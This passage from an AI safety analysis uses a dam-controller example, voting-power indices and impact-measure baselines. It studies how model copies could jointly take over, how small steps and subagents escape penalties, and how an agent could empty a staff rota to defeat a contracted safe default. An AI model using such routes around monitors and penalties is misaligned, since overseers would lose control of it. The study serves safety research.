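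The standard measure assumes that each member votes as if by coin toss, but it can still identify differences in influence that aren't apparent from the number of votes. In the European Council of Ministers of 1958, three countries had 4 votes each, two had 2 and Luxembourg had 1, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could have decided the outcome only if the others had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. If every country had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time by luck.

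The Shapley value applied to voting is called the Shapley–Shubik index. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains that the index treats every order of the voters as equally likely, while the Banzhaf measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Each member of the committee of three gets 1/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/2 on the Banzhaf measure. If the committee needs unanimity, the figures are 1/3 and 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover think the Banzhaf measure concerns influence over a decision, while the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a voter's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

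The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the agents could act, which is itself a default distribution. With three agents, each is equally likely to have zero, one or two others ahead of it. The Banzhaf value instead treats each other agent's choice to act as a coin toss, so the chances that zero, one or two of the others act are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If any one of three copies of the controller can take over alone, a copy matters only when no other has acted, so its influence is 1/3 under the Shapley weights and 1/4 under the Banzhaf weights.

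Max Albert, a critic of the Banzhaf measure, asked why someone who knows nothing about the voters should not consider every *number* of yes votes equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) reply in *The voting power approach* that, with 20 voters, it would be irrational to consider 20 yes votes as likely as 10, because all 20 can vote yes in only one way, while exactly 10 can do so in 184,756 ways. Their reply is persuasive for 20 strangers, but 20 copies of one program are much more likely to vote unanimously than to split evenly.

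### Coin tosses and real elections

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss assumption against election results. If voters tossed coins, large electorates would almost always split nearly evenly, and the chance of casting the deciding vote would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. With 100 times as many voters, that chance would be a tenth as large.

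This prediction implies that percentage margins shrink in proportion to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. In state results from US presidential elections between 1960 and 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. Margins in other American and European elections also shrank much less than the model predicts. When the electorate is 100 times as large, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is therefore closer to a hundredth of what it was than to a tenth.

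This is because national and regional swings move many voters at once, so their votes are correlated. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from each election and randomly reassigned congressional districts to states. With the correlations gone, the best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected from coin tosses.

Felsenthal and Machover had already answered the charge that the assumption is unrealistic. They intend the measure for people designing a constitution, who need to know how much power the voting rule itself gives each member, whatever the members later want. Forecasting is not its main purpose. They compare this to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful.

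*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives this defence some experimental support. People traded votes in supervised chat rooms designed to reduce or eliminate other political forces. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while the number of votes they held did not. However, the experiment removed many of the influences that make real votes correlate.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political loyalties, but they object to ignoring a pattern that appeared in every voting system they examined. They add that a model can treat all voters alike without assuming that they vote independently. Ingham and Kolodny raise a related problem with measures that ignore voting patterns. Such measures give members of a persistent minority, a group that always loses, as much power as anyone else.

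The defence works best when the designers don't know how the members will vote. With copies of an AI model, the designers know from the start that several members run the same program, so the correlation is part of the design. Felsenthal and Machover themselves rescore voters who agree to always vote together. In the 1958 Council, the separate scores of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three would have scored 0.75. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to voters who act in teams.

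### Copies of one model

Suppose each of the three copies tries to take over the dam on a given night with probability 0.1. The copies may choose independently or always make the same choice. The last three columns of the table show the drop in the chance of a takeover if the staff remove one copy, the drop if they replace the shared program with an idle one, and each copy's Shapley value.

| Copies needed and how they choose | Chance of takeover | Remove one copy | Replace the program | Shapley value |
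|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one, independently | 0.271 | 0.081 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Any one, always alike | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| All three, independently | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| All three, always alike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 |

Requiring all three copies to cooperate cuts the risk from 0.271 to 0.001 if they choose independently, but if they always choose alike, the risk is 0.1 with or without this requirement.

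Staff deciding whether to switch off one machine need the figure for removing one copy, because the others will keep running. A developer deciding whether to release the program needs the figure for replacing it everywhere, including any effect on people who can predict what it will do. The Shapley value suits an insurer dividing the cost of one takeover among the owners of the machines. If nobody knows which other copies are running, and each is equally likely to be on or off, the Banzhaf weights give the average effect of adding one more.

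Responsibility also depends on who could have acted differently. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, count an alternative only if an agent, or a group acting together, could have carried it out. In their example, the causal model allows a person to abort a process, but no one could have responded in the time available. If any of the three copies can take over, no single copy could have prevented the takeover by holding back. All three could have prevented it together if they had some way to coordinate, and an engineer able to change the shared program in time could have prevented it alone.

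Correlation also makes it easy to confuse what a copy causes with what its choice reveals. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes a voter's power as

P(passes | the voter says yes) − P(passes | the voter says no)

One measure of an agent's influence in a majority vote is the probability that a proposal passes given that the agent votes yes, minus the probability that it passes given that the agent votes no. When votes are independent, this difference equals the agent's chance of casting the deciding vote. When three copies always vote the same way, and the formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, the difference is 1 for every copy, even though changing a single copy's vote would never change the result. Observing one copy's vote reveals how all three voted, so the formula assigns each copy the influence of the program they share.

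The same problem arises if the staff try to keep a human in charge by putting decisions to a vote. Suppose the operator and two copies of the controller vote on whether to open the gate, and two votes are enough to open it. The coin-toss measure gives the operator a power of 0.5. But if the copies always agree, the operator's power is 0 and the program alone decides whether the gate opens.

Real copies don't always agree. Jiang and colleagues had a language model judge the same medical answers three times, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and the three verdicts still split two to one on 5.34% of the criteria. Any given pair of verdicts therefore differed about 3.6% of the time, so an operator voting alongside two such judges would have a power of about 0.036. Copies that receive different information would probably disagree more often. But in simulations by Tang and colleagues,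 agents tended to raise and lower the risk of an extreme event together. A shared model could explain this, but so could reactions to the same events.

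## Can the agent's own actions weaken the baseline?

Under a stepwise baseline, the agent's earlier changes become part of the reference for its next action, so no single comparison covers everything it has done.

### Small steps

Suppose the dam's staff keep a score of how much people in the valley can still achieve without the controller's cooperation. The score is 100 when they switch the controller on. Each month the controller takes over one more routine task, and the score falls by 5% of its current value. The staff allow a loss of at most 6% in any one step, and the controller never exceeds that limit. After ten months the score is 100 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60, so people have lost about 40% of what they could achieve on their own.

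Comparing each score with the one at switch-on would have revealed the problem in the second month, when the total loss reached 9.75%. But this comparison also includes changes that the controller did not cause. For example, if rust in the hand-operated gear would have lowered the score by 20% with or without the controller, the comparison would include that loss too.

| What happens over ten months | Largest monthly loss, stepwise inaction | Total loss, starting state | Total loss, inaction |
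|---|---|---|---|
| The controller takes over ten tasks | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| The gear rusts | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Both | 5% | 52% | 40% |

The inaction baseline isolates the controller's share in all three rows, because the gear rusts in that baseline too. But to use it, the staff have to estimate what would have happened over ten months without the controller's actions, and the estimate gets worse every year.

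With the stepwise baseline, the staff miss the decline because they limit only the loss at each step. If they added up the monthly losses in points (5 + 4.75 + 4.51 and so on), they would get 40. An impact penalty adds up losses this way, so the controller is penalized for the whole decline. It will still cause the decline if each month's reward exceeds that month's penalty.

Overman and Bayati replace the penalty's fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent works, and they guarantee a maximum rate of violations. If a violation means a single action that exceeds the limit, no violation occurs during the decline at the dam.

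AI companies face the same choice when they assess a new model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. If ten models in turn each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, but each model looks nearly harmless against a post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline shows the whole rise, but makes the tenth developer's model look responsible for what the other nine added. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state which one they chose.

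*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, names six companies whose safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It warns that standards could erode suddenly, if one company takes weaker precautions and many others follow, or gradually, through small increases in risk that nobody notices (a "boiling frog" effect).

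A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. At the dam, twenty losses of 2.5% also leave a score of about 60. A single developer could not get around a limit on the loss per year by splitting its steps. But with ten developers each adding 1% a month, the total still grows by about 10% a month.

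The same arithmetic applies to human control in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a coordinated power grab by AI, because machines become more competitive than people in almost every role. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss through "small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money.

In these accounts, people make many of the transfers themselves, so a penalty on an AI's actions could miss them even with a fixed reference. Comparing people's power with its level on a fixed date would catch these transfers, whoever made them, but would also require a way to tell help from displacement. An operator who stops calculating water levels by hand has lost a skill, but may control the dam better than before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists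 this distinction as a research priority, along with finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. It suggests that long-term studies might detect the decline before the worst effects occur.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) formally models gradual loss of control with a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that people have lost control. Each action raises the meter by an amount that the designer assigns to that action's risk, plus random noise. One condition for a safe agent is that no action may raise the expected reading above what a no-op would produce.

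This condition limits the agent only relative to the no-op. Suppose people get out of practice while the controller sits idle, so that even a no-op raises the meter by 0.05. Ten permitted moves could then raise it from 0 to 0.5. Nayebi's theorem about loss of control treats the meter as having no upward trend when the agent behaves safely, which requires a no-op that leaves it unchanged. Under that assumption, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most

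exp(−λ²/(2T))

For λ = 0.9, this limit is 96% over 10 rounds and 99.6% over 100 rounds. The true probability may be far lower, but the guarantee is weak and gets weaker the longer the agent runs.

### Power held by another machine

A penalty can also miss power held by another machine. In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong examined how impact penalties behave when an agent has created a *subagent*, a second machine that works towards the agent's goal. He found that a penalty defined by the agent's own options may not count what the subagent can do.

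The reason is in the formula. For each auxiliary goal, let

P = V(s) − V(s′)

where V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's attainable utilities in the actual state and the baseline state. A penalty on lost power uses max(−P, 0), a penalty on gained power uses max(P, 0), and an absolute penalty uses both. In each case, V is a maximum over the policies of one agent.

If both machines pursued the goal together, they could obtain at least V(s), because the second machine could always go on behaving as it does now. The pair therefore has at least as much power as the agent alone. If the designer penalizes lost power, more power means a smaller penalty, so a limit on the agent's losses also limits the pair's losses. If the designer penalizes gained power, the pair's true score may be much higher than the score the designer calculates for the agent.

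Suppose a second machine has sole control of the dam and keeps the town dry whatever the controller does. The controller can then attain utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four outcomes, the same as after it opened the gate. Together, the two machines could attain 1 for every outcome. The table compares both sets of values with the idle controller's 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0.

| Changes that count | Score for the controller alone | Score for both machines together |
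|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.225 | 0 |
| Gains | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| All changes | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The designer sees only the first column. When all changes are counted, the controller gets the same score as if it had only opened the gate, even though the two machines together have as much control as they would after a takeover.

Measures of the state of the world avoid this problem if they use the inaction baseline. Armstrong's example is "twenty billion questions", a penalty that compares the expected values of a large number of variables. The agent can't change the baseline, and a flooded field counts as a deviation no matter which machine flooded it.

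*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains why even these measures fail with the stepwise baseline. If the agent's last action was a no-op, replacing it with a no-op changes nothing, so the actual and baseline states are identical in a deterministic world. The deviation is zero under any measure, whatever the other machine is doing. In a world with random events, the deviation partly measures randomness.

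Armstrong's summary post, *Subagents and impact measures*, collects the results:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | Fails | Holds |
| Power the agent has lost | Fails | Holds |
| Power the agent has gained | Fails | Mostly fails |

The last entry is "mostly" because a penalty on gains still limits what the machines actually do. If the farmland floods, the controller obtains the auxiliary reward for flooded farmland, and the penalty counts that gain. But the penalty may not count the second machine's unused ability to flood the farmland.

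Armstrong thought the results undermined attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, because relative reachability was meant to ensure that an agent kept enough power to reach many states. He wished the reverse were true, since he considered limiting an AI's growth in power the more important purpose. Formally, however, the difference lies in whether the penalty counts gains. The rule that counts gains did better in the off-switch gridworld, where counting them stopped the agent from disabling its switch, but a second machine weakens that rule.

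These results about formulas show what a penalty fails to measure, but not how likely an AI is to exploit the omission.

### Proposed repairs

One commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* saw the problem as another case of delayed effects. Inaction rollouts would include what the second machine does later, as long as the auxiliary rewards depend on what happens in the world, not just on what the agent does. At the dam, a reward for flooded farmland would meet this condition, but a reward for the controller itself flooding the farmland would not. Designers could also add a reward for reaching any state other than the starting one, so that any change the second machine made would count.

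Armstrong first objected that choosing suitable rewards requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspected was impossible. The commenter answered that designers only have to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's second objection is harder to answer. To deter the agent, the penalty for creating the second machine must exceed the total penalty for doing the job safely. It may not, because the agent is penalised once and then avoids later penalties. If safe work incurs 10 penalty points in total, a single penalty of 4 won't deter the agent. The commenter conceded that the agent might benefit, since a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise harmless actions repeatedly, as it did with the car on the winding road.

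Turner tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. The agent would then be penalized for becoming better able to do its task, so any trick that lowered its measured power would also have to limit its ability to do what it wanted. Armstrong pointed out that the penalty is still zero whenever the agent takes the no-op action. Turner agreed that this problem remained, and took the fact that it had survived several redesigns as some evidence that it was hard to solve.

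The change has another drawback. Krakovna objected that this version could not prevent side effects even in principle. Turner agreed that it was unsuitable for ordinary side effects, and said he had designed it to limit power-seeking by superintelligent systems. Krakovna answered that such a system might cause a catastrophe without seeking power. She imagined an AI that earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape, which might leave its ability to earn reward unchanged.

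Rohin Shah doubted that the idea was clear even for power. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, lengthen the working day, or switch to a better source of steel.

Koen Holtman considered deleting the no-op term from the penalty. The agent would then be penalized for everything it could attain, rather than for the difference from inaction, so matching the baseline would no longer bring the penalty to zero. Holtman saw that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. At the dam, if engineers drained the reservoir for repairs, the controller's penalty would rise, because it would obtain the reward for a drained reservoir without doing anything. Turner thought the proposal might still be decent if the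 agent could observe only part of the world.

Holtman thought the underlying problem was that the formula cannot distinguish people from subagents. Whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase depends on his age and many other things, so Holtman thought a robust measure would probably have to include details of its setting. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

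Later work restricts which agents an AI may create, instead of trying to measure their power. *Corrigible* agents accept correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent loses reward for creating non-corrigible agents or agents that could create them. The analysis assumes that designers already know which actions create such agents.

Nayebi instead requires every new agent to inherit the original agent's values. This works as long as nobody alters the agents. No program can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Someone could write an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computation finishes, so a perfect checker would solve the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but certifying a thousand steps doesn't guarantee that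 the agent will behave on the next one.

### Setting the default before anyone sees the score

If a score has consequences, whoever is being scored has a reason to choose a baseline that improves it. Turner once suggested that almost any action could serve as the no-op, even a random one, as long as it did not systematically help the agent. That condition is hard to meet when the person choosing the no-op has money at stake.

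Hao-Hsuan Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes charging an AI agent a risk *toll* before each action that affects the outside world. The toll is

risk of loss after the action − risk of loss after the safe default

and the agent pays nothing if the result is negative. The safe default is the action that serves the same intent while committing the least to the outside world. For sending an email it is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval. The contract fixes these pairs in advance.

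Suppose a flooded town costs $100 million and flooded farmland costs $30 million, and let risk be the expected loss. The controller floods the farmland, which keeps the town dry. If the default is to wait, the expected loss after the default is $90 million, so the toll is zero. If the default is to ask the human operator, who opens the gate 80% of the time, the expected loss is $18 million and the toll is $12 million. If the default is to open the gate, the toll is $30 million. If the company operating the controller could choose the default after seeing the tolls, it would choose waiting.

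The definition of a priced action also contains a baseline, the contract's no-op. An action is priced only if its effect on the outside world differs from the no-op's. If the no-op is waiting, the controller's waiting is never priced, even though it usually floods the town.

The first of Chen's four main results is that the toll is well defined once the contract fixes the safe default, the measure of risk, the policy the agent follows afterwards, the models used for prediction, and the unit within which exposure accumulates. Different choices give different tolls, and the theorem does not determine which are correct.

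The second result is that an agent can't lower its total toll by dividing a large action into small ones. Let E be the total exposure so far and Φ(E) the total toll for that exposure. An action that raises exposure from E₁ to E₂ adds a toll of Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁), and the intermediate terms cancel when the agent takes several actions. If Φ(E) = E², one action with an exposure of 10 has a toll of 100. Ten actions with an exposure of 1 each have tolls of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. If the count restarted before each action, the total would be only 10.

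The third result is that an irreversible action has a positive penalty if, under at least one of the models, it never turns out better than its default and sometimes turns out worse by more than any later action could repair.

The last is a budget, which lets the agent act only if a cautious estimate of the action's toll fits within what remains. Otherwise, the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. If there is a 95% probability that none of the estimates is below the actual toll, the total toll stays within the budget with at least 95% probability. If the limit were 6 units in total instead of 6 per step, an agent that had used 5 could not use 5 again.

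The protection against splitting works only if the insurer sees all relevant exposure before pricing the next action, and the agent cannot reset the record by opening a new session, relabelling an action or working through another agent. This is a demanding assumption, and Chen says that simple contracts fail it by default. The remedy is for the contract to combine the accounts of everything under common control. Legal rules then determine whose actions belong together, which the impact formulas could not do. A companion paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), covers operators who try to lower their tolls.

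Chen also does not claim that tolls make agents safer. An agent may refuse to act because no safer substitute exists, or may shift towards actions that cause losses elsewhere. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies the scheme to the tool calls of language-model agents and also limits its guarantee to the budget.

An agent can weaken even a default fixed by contract, because the contract fixes an action and not its result. Suppose the default is to ask the operator, but the controller has already changed the rota so that nobody is on shift. The request goes unanswered, the expected loss after the default rises from $18 million to $90 million, and the toll for flooding the farmland falls from $12 million to zero. Whether the controller paid for changing the rota depends on what it is assumed, under the contract, to do next. The change costs $72 million if the controller is assumed to ask the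 operator when the water rises, but nothing if it is assumed to open the gate itself.
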